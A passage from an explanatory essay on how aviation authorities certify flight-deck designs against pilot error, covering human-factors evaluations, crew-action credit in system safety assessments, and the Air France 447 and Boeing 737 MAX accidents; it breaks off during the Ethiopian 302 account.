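| (c) Predictable behaviour | Pilots can anticipate the mode dropping out, and notice when it does | Simulator evaluation, then simulator test |
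| (c) Intervention | Pilots can switch modes or take over in time | Simulator test, confirmed in flight |
| (d) Error management | Pilots can catch a wrongly set height | Analysis of likely errors, then simulator test |
| 25.1523 Minimum crew | Two pilots can still do all their other work | Workload assessment |

The next step is to choose scenarios, such as a routine descent or one in which the controller changes the clearance halfway down. In a third scenario, the wind might shift and the mode disengage while the crew is talking on the radio and handling a minor electrical fault. The FAA points out that during a malfunction the crew must still fly, navigate and communicate, as well as handle the extra tasks. It also tells manufacturers to state each scenario's objectives and assumptions before running it, which makes it harder to explain away an unfavorable result.

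Choosing the pilots is harder. A manufacturer's own test pilots are easy to recruit, but they know far more about autopilots than most airline pilots do. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, an industry white paper, proposes best practices because existing guidance lacks detailed selection criteria. The pilots also need the right amount of training. In a presentation on the helicopter version of the rule, EASA makes the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that crews know the system well enough that unfamiliarity doesn't bias the results. But coaching crews on the exact trap in the scenario would prepare them too well.

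During the sessions, observers note what the crews do, including errors that the crews correct themselves, and may also film the crews. EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-07* (2023) says that manufacturers may collect psychophysiological data, meaning bodily signs of mental state such as heart rate, to confirm or complement what observers see. For the new mode, it would help to ask each crew afterwards what they thought the autopilot was doing at the critical moment, because a crew can act correctly even if they have misunderstood it.

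Suppose three of the eight crews who fly the third scenario do not notice that the mode has dropped out. The FAA gives three possible explanations for errors in an evaluation: the design, procedures or training need to change; the scenario was unrealistically hard; or the pilots had too little training before the evaluation. The manufacturer could check the second explanation by comparing the scenario with real descents, and the third by asking the three crews whether they knew that the mode could drop out. If they knew and still missed it, more classroom time probably won't help much.

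The manufacturer might then redesign the mode to warn pilots before it drops out and to play a sound when the label changes. It could instead leave the mode unchanged and add a procedure. Under EASA's revised guidance, a test campaign can lead to changes in training and procedures as well as design. But the authorities are wary of using training to make up for poor design, so the manufacturer would need a good reason not to fix the mode itself.

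A new set of crews would try the revised version, since the first eight now know about the trap. If they cope, the manufacturer would repeat the key scenarios as a formal test in a simulator with the final hardware and software, while an official watches. Flight tests would confirm that the mode works in the air, though they give the least control over conditions. The authority would accept the reports as evidence of compliance, and the manufacturer would pass its assumptions about what pilots know of the mode to the people who approve the training.

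### No error rate, sample size or comparison

Manufacturers do not have to show under this rule that pilots make fewer than a certain number of errors. The FAA writes that "it is not feasible to establish criteria for error frequency" in these evaluations, and EASA took the same view in its original guidance. A manufacturer may still offer a quantitative argument, but must then show that its method is valid.

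The rule also sets no minimum number of pilots, and the FAA's circular leaves the choice of participants to discussion between the manufacturer and the authority. If a design would lead one crew in five into a particular error, the chance of seeing that error at least once in a simulator test with ten crews is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it would affect only one crew in a hundred, the chance is about 10%. Even if all ten crews succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Simulator sessions are therefore good for finding common problems, but they can't show that a problem is rare, let alone confirm the one-in-100,000 figures in a system safety assessment.

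The manufacturer also does not have to show that crews do at least as well as they did on an older flight deck. It may use an older design as evidence, through a statement of similarity, but it doesn't have to. The guidance does contain one small comparison of this kind. A manufacturer that labels controls with icons should show that pilots identify them as quickly and accurately as text labels, or that any difference is harmless. That is feasible because a pilot can identify dozens of icons in an hour. Comparing how crews respond to a surprising mode change is harder, because the same change can surprise a crew only once.

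### Minimum crew and workload

A separate and older rule, 25.1523, determines how many pilots an aircraft needs. The manufacturer must establish a minimum crew that is sufficient for safe operation, considering the workload on each member, how easily the right person can operate the necessary controls, and the kind of operation. Appendix D to the airworthiness rules gives the criteria. It begins with six basic functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It then lists ten workload factors, which in summary are:

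1. how easily the crew can reach and operate the controls
2. how visible the instruments and warnings are, and how well they direct the crew to the right action
3. the number, urgency and complexity of procedures
4. the degree and duration of concentrated mental and physical effort, both in normal flight and in emergencies
5. how much the crew must monitor the systems en route
6. tasks that take a crew member away from their station
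7. how far automation isolates failures or switches to a backup without help from the crew
8. the work of communication and navigation
9. the extra work if one emergency leads to another
10. incapacitation of a crew member, if the operating rules require at least two pilots

Appendix D does not set a maximum for any of these. One method in AC 25.1523-1, the FAA's guidance on minimum crew, compares the time tasks take with the time available. A pilot with 45 seconds of work in a particular minute is 75% occupied. The calculation works better for visible actions, such as setting a frequency, than for thinking. According to the same guidance, the most common basis for accepting a new design is comparison with flight decks already proven in service. So the authorities use older aircraft as a benchmark for workload, although they do not require one for error.

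The two rules overlap when a manufacturer adds equipment. The FAA wants the manufacturer to evaluate the workload from each new system alone and in combination with the others, because a display that is easy to use by itself may compete for attention with several others. Added workload does not always rule out a system. EASA gives the example of a new display that takes time to look at but provides information valuable enough to justify that time.

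Measuring workload is a poor way to detect the kind of error that brought down flight 214. A pilot who wrongly believes that the autothrottle is controlling the speed has less to do and might well report a comfortable workload until the last few seconds. This is the main reason to have 25.1302 in addition to the minimum-crew rule. EASA explains that that rule has a different purpose and doesn't address the usability of controls and information generally enough.

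### Criticisms and the authorities' replies

An obvious criticism is that the rule depends too much on judgement. According to the guidance, a session may produce no errors only because the scenarios were too simple, or produce errors because they were too hard. That could let a determined manufacturer explain away almost any result, or a determined official reject it. The authorities partly accept this criticism. EASA has written that compliance with requirements about human abilities is "subject to a great deal of interpretation", and both agencies offer their structured process as a way to make decisions more consistent. Stating assumptions in advance also helps, but decisions that are consistent between projects can still be wrong.

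The quality of the observations matters as much as their interpretation. EASA's 2022 draft called for manufacturers to systematically record their assessments on video. Some commenters objected to a mandate, and EASA agreed that it could not impose one through guidance. It deleted the word "systematically", but added that a manufacturer that does not film must be able to show that its observers' data are exhaustive. That seems like a sensible compromise. The condition is demanding because an observer can easily miss a two-second glance at a mode label, and no one can go back and look for it without a recording.

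Statements of similarity spare manufacturers from proving the same thing repeatedly, and a long service record is better evidence than a few simulator sessions. But a good record can hide a trap that rarely matters. Before July 2013, anyone comparing a new autothrottle with the 777's could have pointed to many years of successful operation. The FAA requires care with this argument, because two features that work well on separate aircraft may be incompatible on one flight deck. It also suggests searching service experience for known errors on similar equipment. That would have helped with HOLD only if someone had collected reports from pilots who noticed the problem and recovered.

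Critics might also see a loophole in the phrase "to the extent practicable", because a manufacturer could use it to argue that helping pilots manage an error would cost too much. The FAA confirms that the phrase covers economic as well as operational practicability, and says it wants to consider whether the safety benefit justifies the cost before imposing requirements. EASA seems to have found the qualification unnecessary for helicopters, since the error-management paragraph in its *CS 27.1301 Function and installation*, which includes the small-helicopter version of the rule, omits it.

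The most serious limitation is that this evidence about pilots stays largely separate from the calculation of risk. The FAA says that the methods for showing error management complement the system safety assessment but are "separate and distinct" from it. It has a good reason for this, since nobody can turn eight simulator sessions into a credible probability. But the safety assessment may assume that a pilot will respond correctly to a failure, and meeting 25.1302 does not establish how often pilots will do so.

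## Counting on the crew in a system safety assessment

A different rule, 25.1309, governs the system safety assessment, which brings pilots into the calculation of risk. Crew procedures have long been part of fail-safe design, alongside redundancy and physical separation, so it is normal for an applicant to take credit for crew action. The applicant must persuade the authority that pilots will respond, but doesn't have to estimate how often they will fail to.

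### The rule and its guidance on pilots

The American criteria date from 1970. A major revision, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect in September 2024 and brought them close to Europe's CS 25.1309. EASA had adopted some of the same changes in 2003 and others, on hidden failures, in January 2020.

Paragraph (b) contains the limits on major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions, and paragraph (c) requires the aircraft to inform pilots of unsafe system operating conditions so that they can take corrective action "in a timely manner". The FAA added those four words after the Brazilian and Canadian authorities and Boeing asked for them. Canada also objected that the draft required "the applicant" to provide the information, which a manufacturer could have read as permission to supply a document or a training course. The final version requires the airplane and its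 systems to provide it.

An unsafe system operating condition is one that would lead to, or significantly contribute to, a hazardous or catastrophic outcome if the crew did not detect and deal with it. So paragraph (c) is likely to apply whenever an applicant relies on pilots to prevent such an outcome.

The FAA's guidance on the rule offers a test because quantitative assessments of crew error are "not currently considered feasible". If pilots can recognise the failure indications and the response would not overload them, their actions "can be considered to be satisfactorily accomplished" in the analysis. If pilots cannot perform those actions satisfactorily, the applicant must change the tasks or the system.

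The assessment must therefore either assume that the pilots respond every time or leave their response out. The phrase "for the purposes of the analysis" suggests that the FAA knows this is a simplification.

### Conditions for taking credit

The FAA's conditions are spread over several chapters of the guidance, but they come down to four:

- **A recognisable indication.** The applicant must verify that the system really provides the indication, whatever the cause of the failure and the phase of flight, and that pilots will recognise it. The indication can be a light, a sound or a message, or the behaviour of the aircraft itself, such as buffeting.
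- **Enough time.** If pilots must act immediately, the warning has to rouse them while they and the aircraft are still capable of preventing a catastrophe. The low-speed alert on Asiana flight 214, which sounded 11 seconds before impact, would have trouble meeting this condition.
- **Tolerable workload.** Dealing with the failure must not jeopardise the crew's other safety-related tasks. The applicant should also consider how many other failure conditions the crew might face, since this can affect how well they perform.
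- **Ordinary skill.** The action must not require exceptional skill or strength.

The FAA also wants the flight manual to describe any crew action that the safety assessment relies on. It warns applicants not to use crew action "in lieu of appropriate system design" and tells them to consider what happens if pilots do the wrong thing or nothing. The 2024 edition of the guidance puts more emphasis on documenting pilot response times, because Congress asked for this in a 2020 law that followed the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

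To check the conditions, the applicant consults engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists and looks at relevant service experience. Complex situations may need confirmation in a simulator or in flight. The standard of proof is a "reasonable expectation" that the crew will act successfully and in time. A specialist who thinks that 99 crews out of 100 would cope could honestly sign a statement that this standard is met, although for some failures that success rate is far too low.

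### A worked example

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. Its effect is major if the pilots respond correctly, but it destroys the aircraft if they do nothing. The rate of catastrophes is the failure rate multiplied by the proportion of crews who do nothing. The table below applies this calculation to the fleet from the earlier discussion of probability limits. That fleet flies 60 million hours in its lifetime, so it would experience the failure about 600 times.

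| Crews who miss the failure | Catastrophes per flight hour | Aircraft lost over the fleet's life | Against the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Meets it; the major limit applies |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.06 | Exactly at the limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.6 | 10 times too high |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 6 | 100 times too high |
| All | 10⁻⁵ | 600 | 10,000 times too high |

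If the authority accepts that pilots will always act, the design complies, because once in 100,000 hours is the limit for a major failure condition. If pilots miss the failure 1 time in 100, an aircraft crashes every 10 million hours on average, which is a hundred times the catastrophic limit. The highest acceptable miss rate is:

10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000

For a catastrophic failure condition, the FAA may still count a result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, which would raise the allowable miss rate to about 1 in 3,300. The calculation leaves out the ban on single failures. If one broken part would bring down the aircraft whenever the pilots missed the warning, an authority that gave no credit for their action would reject the design however rarely the part failed.

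The guidance does not call for this calculation, but it does call for a very similar one about the warning. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the FAA requires the combination of that failure and a broken warning to be extremely improbable. In the example, the warning could be broken no more than 1 time in 10,000. The agency uses the same numbers to illustrate hidden faults, where a component that fails once in 100,000 hours limits the probability of the hidden fault to 1 in 10,000. So the applicant must show that the warning meets this limit, and may then assume that the pilots act on it every time.

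Nobody could confirm the assumption about the pilots by experiment, because showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 surprised crews without a single miss (−ln 0.05 ÷ 10⁻⁴). Service experience could not confirm it either, and could disprove it only through an accident. If the failure occurred 600 times in the fleet's lifetime and every crew handled it correctly, that would only show, with the same confidence, that the miss rate was below 1 in 200.

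### The loss of airspeed on Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft had temporarily lost its airspeed readings, a failure for which the crew had a procedure. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes the sequence of events in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

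The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet. The captain left the cockpit at around 2:02 UTC, leaving two copilots at the controls. About six minutes later they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar. At 2:10:05 the speed readings became incorrect. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air.

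The flight control system rejected the data, "reacting as designed", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode in which the computers no longer fully protect the aircraft against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

Pilots usually respond to unreliable airspeed by flying a known combination of pitch and thrust, which keeps the speed safe without a reading. The copilots did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with that procedure, and the pilot flying made inputs that destabilised the flight path. The other copilot was slow to notice, and the pilot flying did not correct enough. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely, less than a minute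 after the autopilot disconnected.

The captain came back after about a minute and a half, when the aircraft was already stalled. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the readings went wrong.

#### Why "major" was an assumption about pilots

Airbus had kept the failure classified as major, but the Paris appeal court thought it was hazardous, according to *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), the court's list of the faults for which it held the companies responsible.

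A hazardous failure condition differs from a major one largely in that the pilots can't be relied on to do their tasks properly. Keeping the failure in the major class therefore implied that an ordinary crew would recognise the loss of airspeed, take over from the autopilot and keep the aircraft under control. The effect on flight 447 was worse than either class allows for.

The BEA studied earlier cases of lost or abnormal airspeed in cruise on the A330 and the closely related A340. The Cour d'appel de Paris found that Air France crews had repeatedly had incidents in 2008 and 2009 in which ice crystals blocked the probes at high altitude. It criticised the airline for mishandling the crews' safety reports and not giving pilots the information they needed.

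These incidents, in which crews lost their airspeed readings and landed safely, were some evidence that crews can cope, but it was weak. If 30 crews had faced the failure and all of them had coped, the true miss rate could still have been almost 10% (1 − 0.05^(1/30), at 95% confidence). The incidents were much stronger evidence about the probes, because they showed that a single cause, ice, could block several at once, and redundant probes offer little protection against that.

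The accident can also be compared with the FAA's current conditions for credit, although these date from 2024, long after Airbus certified the A330.

| Condition | Flight 447 |
|---|---|
| Recognisable indication | The autopilot disconnected and the readings disagreed, but no message explained the cause in the first seconds |
| Enough time | The aircraft left its flight envelope in under a minute, although experts told the court it was still recoverable at 35,000 feet |
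| Tolerable workload | Two copilots had to fly by hand and diagnose the fault, with the captain absent for the first minute and a half |
| Ordinary skill | Neither copilot had training in flying by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed, according to AVweb |

The last row is a problem for any safety assessment that assumes trained pilots. These pilots had not practised flying a fixed pitch and thrust in the conditions where they needed it. An engineer could still reasonably have judged that ordinary skill was enough, because the task is not exceptionally difficult. Whether that judgement is right depends on what airlines teach, which the manufacturer influences but does not control.

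The accident also shows that the worked example is too simple in dividing crews into those who respond and those who don't. The pilots of flight 447 did respond, and their inputs made the situation worse.

### The French trial

French courts took almost 17 years to decide whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, but the Paris appeal court sent it to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

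Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each €225,000, the maximum.

Four of the faults concern Airbus. The Cour d'appel de Paris held that the company should have:

1. provided a message explaining the origin of the failure within seconds, once the first incidents involving three probes had occurred
2. introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident
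3. classed the failure as more severe than major
4. informed airlines promptly about the risk of icing

The court faulted Air France for missing or unsuitable training and for responding inadequately to its crews' reports. It rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes broke the chain of causation, and called Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible", as Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports.

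The BEA's summary of causes is very different from the court's account, because most of it describes what the crew did or failed to do. But the two are compatible. The BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame, so its list of crew errors is not a finding that the crew was at fault. The court was asking why the pilots were so badly prepared to respond.

The finding about classification matters most for certification. The court reasoned that classifying the failure as major kept EASA from ordering changes to the procedure and to pilot training, and prevented the grounding of the aircraft, which a hazardous classification would have permitted. If this is right, the assumption about pilots was partly self-defeating, because the major classification presupposed that crews could handle the failure but made it harder to require the training that would have helped them do so.

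The court called Airbus's contribution to the accident indirect but certain. "Certain" seems a strong word, since a stricter class would have had to lead to an order from EASA, then to a new training programme, and then to different behaviour by two particular copilots. The trial court had also doubted the causal link. But it is hard to dispute that a stricter class would have made the accident less likely.

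The conviction may not be final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. The company pointed out that the verdict contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions.

### Should pilots have failure rates?

One response to the accident would be to replace the yes-or-no test with an estimate of how often pilots fail. Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for making such estimates, and the nuclear industry developed much of it for control-room operators. The analyst breaks a task into steps, gives each step a basic error probability, and adjusts that probability for conditions such as stress, time pressure, training and display quality.

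For the failure in the worked example, an analyst might start with 1 error in 1,000 for a trained pilot who gets a clear warning. Multiplying by 5 for high stress and by 2 for a confusing set of messages gives 1 in 100. These figures are invented, and a second analyst might choose 2 instead of 5 for the stress, which is roughly what critics dislike about the method.

The argument in favour is that the present approach already uses a number, because treating the pilots' action as accomplished assumes a miss rate of zero. Nobody believes that rate, and almost any honest estimate would be more accurate and more cautious. The numbers for hardware are not especially good either. The FAA admits that data on component failures are typically too imprecise for accurate estimates, which is why it speaks of limits "on the order of" a value. It also publishes probabilities that applicants may use for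 certain weather and operating conditions, and will consider others supported by statistically valid data or service experience.

Such data rarely exist for crew errors. Pilots in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong, and real surprises are too rare to provide a reliable error rate. The leeway for hardware is a factor of two or three, but plausible miss rates for a surprised crew might easily differ by a factor of a hundred. In the worked example, a difference that large would turn a design that just meets the limit into one that loses six aircraft.

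A miss rate is also much less stable than the failure rate of a valve, because it depends on the warning, the training and when the failure occurs. A single figure for "loss of airspeed in cruise" would average over airlines that had practised the manoeuvre and airlines that had not, and would understate the danger to the second group.

Engineers can multiply the two pilots' chances of missing the failure only if the pilots' errors are independent. If each pilot misses it 1 time in 100, independence would make the chance that both miss it 1 in 10,000, as the example requires. But two pilots in one cockpit see the same displays, have usually had the same training, and influence each other. On flight 447, a single blockage confused both copilots, and neither called for the procedure. Engineers look for common causes when they multiply the probabilities of hardware failures, and they would have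 to do the same for people, with much less evidence.

Manufacturers have worked on a more modest task, predicting which errors pilots might make. A review by the manufacturers' association, GAMA (2023), listed assumptions about crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among the topics that needed work. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) set out a method for identifying errors a qualified crew might make in normal and abnormal conditions. It covers omissions as well as errors of commission, in which pilots do something wrong. For cases like flight 447, a list of possible wrong inputs would be useful even without probabilities.

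Because of these objections, human reliability figures can't prove that a design meets a limit of one in a billion. The backward calculation in the example can still be used, since it needs only the failure rate and the limit to determine how reliable the crew would have to be, and no data on pilots. An authority could then ask its specialists whether surprised pilots could plausibly achieve 1 miss in 10,000, which is more specific than asking whether there is a "reasonable expectation" that they will act.

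Existing guidance gives some support for this. If an applicant cannot validate an assumption that is critical to the result, the FAA wants extra caution in the analysis or the design. Without that caution, the applicant should show that the conclusion doesn't depend much on the uncertainty, but the conclusion in the example depends on it almost entirely.

Applying that principle to crew action would push the applicant to make the failure rarer. If the failure occurred once in 10 million hours instead of once in 100,000, a miss rate of 1 in 100 would meet the catastrophic limit. Making it that rare might require another independent sensor or a second computer, which would add cost and weight, whereas the two pilots are already on board.

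## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but judged the effect tolerable because it assumed pilots would notice the movement and correct it within about four seconds.

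### What MCAS did and how it grew

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found that these changes tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing adjusted the aerodynamics and added software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which countered the tendency by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots trim the aircraft by setting the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column.

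The version in the accident aircraft worked like this:

1. It operated only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, the stabiliser moved to bring the nose down.
3. Once the angle fell below the threshold, the stabiliser moved back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

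Repeating the nose-down command makes sense if the angle of attack really is too high. But if a sensor is stuck on a high reading, MCAS pushes the nose down again each time the pilots trim it back up. The FAA (2021) lists these repeated commands as the second safety issue in its review of the aircraft's return to service, after MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. These sensors are exposed and fairly easy to damage. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds damaged one on a US aircraft. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single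 sensor failure, "or is there some checking that occurs?" Six months later another engineer wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty, but it did not shut down on either accident flight.

Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the column. The MAX version at first worked only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airliners rarely perform, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, with a new limit of 2.5 degrees, because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall.

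Boeing's managers approved this change on the morning of 30 March. About three hours later Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not determine whether Forkner knew about it.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's judgments about motives, but it matters less for the engineering history, which rests largely on Boeing's own emails and records.

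### How Boeing classified the failure

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" in the normal range of flight conditions and "hazardous" in a wider range that airliners seldom enter. Only a "catastrophic" classification would have required Boeing to use the second sensor, because the rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic outcome.

The hazardous classification turned out to have little effect on the numbers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which the FAA commissioned from specialists at ten aviation authorities and NASA, found that the safety assessment multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance of being in the wider range at the time. To meet the hazardous limit, the failure itself could then be as frequent as:

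10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ per flight hour

This is ten times looser than the limit for a major condition. The reviewers objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from flight-test guidance, where its purpose was to help choose test cases.

Boeing also did not fully update the safety assessment as the design changed. After the 2016 redesign, pilots tested the failure in a simulator again and Boeing kept the classification. But the reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the version with only high-speed settings. Boeing had decided that high speed was still the critical case. A separate analysis of combined failures covered only the worst case for the sensors, a complete failure of one and a wrong reading from the other. That combination was catastrophic even without MCAS, so Boeing did not reopen the analysis when it added MCAS and did not examine the effects of a wrong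 reading from one sensor alone.

Boeing also did not identify MCAS as subject to 25.1302, the rule on flight-deck design and human error, even though pilots had to deal with MCAS when it failed. Pilots had no MCAS switch or display, and a function that works entirely in the background can seem to fall under other rules.

### Where the four seconds came from

The FAA tells test pilots who are evaluating a malfunction to wait before they recover, so that the test allows for an ordinary pilot's delay. The usual allowance is one second to recognise the problem and three to react. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction into a prediction about airline crews. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move:

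0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that pilots could easily overcome that much stabilizer movement. A crew that took ten seconds to respond would face the full 2.5 degrees, because MCAS could move the stabilizer that far in about 9.3 seconds.

The reviewers found no studies behind the FAA's figures. They traced the three seconds to autopilot guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. The guidance stated that recognition time varies with the failure, but manufacturers had to justify only figures shorter than one second.

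Boeing put pilots in a simulator, moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how they responded. The trim wheel beside the pilots turned, the column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor because, it told the NTSB, it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it.

On the real aircraft, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The sensor also corrupts the airspeed and altitude on one pilot's display, and the mismatch with the other pilot's display triggers the messages IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE. The simulator tests included none of this. They may have fairly tested whether pilots can overcome a moving stabiliser, but they left out most of what would stop a crew from noticing that it was moving.

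Even in these easier conditions, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to stop a runaway stabiliser in a 2012 simulator session and judged the outcome catastrophic. Another pilot took about four seconds. The engineer who reported this asked whether Boeing should treat the failure as catastrophic, "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing kept the hazardous classification for this case, reasoning that pilots would be trained and would work as a team. Six versions of an internal document included the ten-second result between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that Boeing had given it to the FAA.

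That session is weak evidence about how often crews fail, because it involved only two pilots in a steadily tightening turn, years before the low-speed version of MCAS existed. But a safety case that depends on every crew responding in about four seconds is seriously weakened if one of two test pilots needs more than ten.

Boeing's engineers also discussed repeated activations. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer wrote that this was probably not a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Boeing concluded that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5 each time, the aircraft is 3 degrees out of trim after three cycles, even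 though the pilot responded every time.

### Lion Air flight 610

The accident aircraft had a replacement left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from the recorders. Times in the table below are measured from when the stick shaker started, which was as the nose wheel left the runway.

| Minutes and seconds | Event |
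|---|---|
| 0:00 | The captain's stick shaker starts, and continues for most of the flight |
| 0:09 | The first officer reports that the airspeeds disagree |
| 0:37 | The first officer reports that the altitudes disagree |
| 1:02 | The captain asks for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed and gets no reply |
| 1:39 | The captain asks the first officer to take control; the first officer says "standby" |
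| 1:58 | The flaps finish retracting, and the stabiliser moves nose-down for about 10 seconds |
| 2:09 | A pilot trims the nose up for 5 seconds, recovering less than half of the movement |
| 2:25 | The crew selects more flap, which keeps MCAS inactive |
| 3:56 | The first officer cannot find the unreliable-airspeed checklist |
| 4:42 | The first officer finds it and starts reading |
| 4:52 | The flaps are fully retracted again, and MCAS resumes |

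The first trim input came 11 seconds after the stabiliser started to move, nearly three times the assumed delay. KNKT, as quoted by AirInsight, found the longer response understandable. The pilots were reacting to the growing force on the column and pulled against it before using the trim switches.

By then the crew had spent two minutes dealing with a false stall warning, conflicting instruments and calls to air traffic control. They were looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, a reasonable choice given the messages on their displays. Boeing expected them to carry out the runaway-stabiliser procedure instead, which ends with moving two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor and trimming by hand with the wheel.

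MCAS did not look much like a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had told the NTSB that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS stopped after ten seconds or as soon as the pilot trimmed against it. 737 pilots are also used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself, because an older function called speed trim routinely moves it. KNKT thought that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim.

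The aircraft should have displayed another message, AOA DISAGREE, which would have pointed to the faulty sensors. It didn't, because a software error had disabled that alert on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each activation until near the end, when their inputs no longer fully reversed its effect. In later simulator tests, investigators found that if the pilot did not trim against MCAS, the column became too heavy to move after two activations.

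A different crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta the night before, with the same fault. After the automatic trimming had activated several times, the captain noticed it and turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches. The captain then turned the motor back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and flew the rest of the way with manual trim. According to FlightGlobal, KNKT said that the crew knew about the sensor repair and that this "may have helped". But according to the extract from KNKT's findings in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they did not record the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches in the aircraft's log, so the next crew took over without that information.

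### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent operators a bulletin about what a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could do. It described repeated nose-down trimming and directed pilots to the runaway-stabiliser procedure, but did not name MCAS. The FAA made a similar warning mandatory the next day. The crew of flight 302 therefore had a written description of the failure, unlike the Lion Air crew.

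Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, and the captain's stick shaker started. After the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, from 4.6 to 2.1 on the trim scale, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain began to trim nose-up about three seconds after MCAS stopped, or some 12 seconds after it started, and recovered only part of the movement. Five seconds after the captain finished, MCAS acted again and took the stabiliser to 0.4. The captain trimmed it back to 2.3.

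The first officer then called for the cutout switches, 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, according to The Seattle Times. When MCAS issued its next command, the stabiliser did not move. The crew had diagnosed the problem and used the switches as Boeing and the FAA had instructed.

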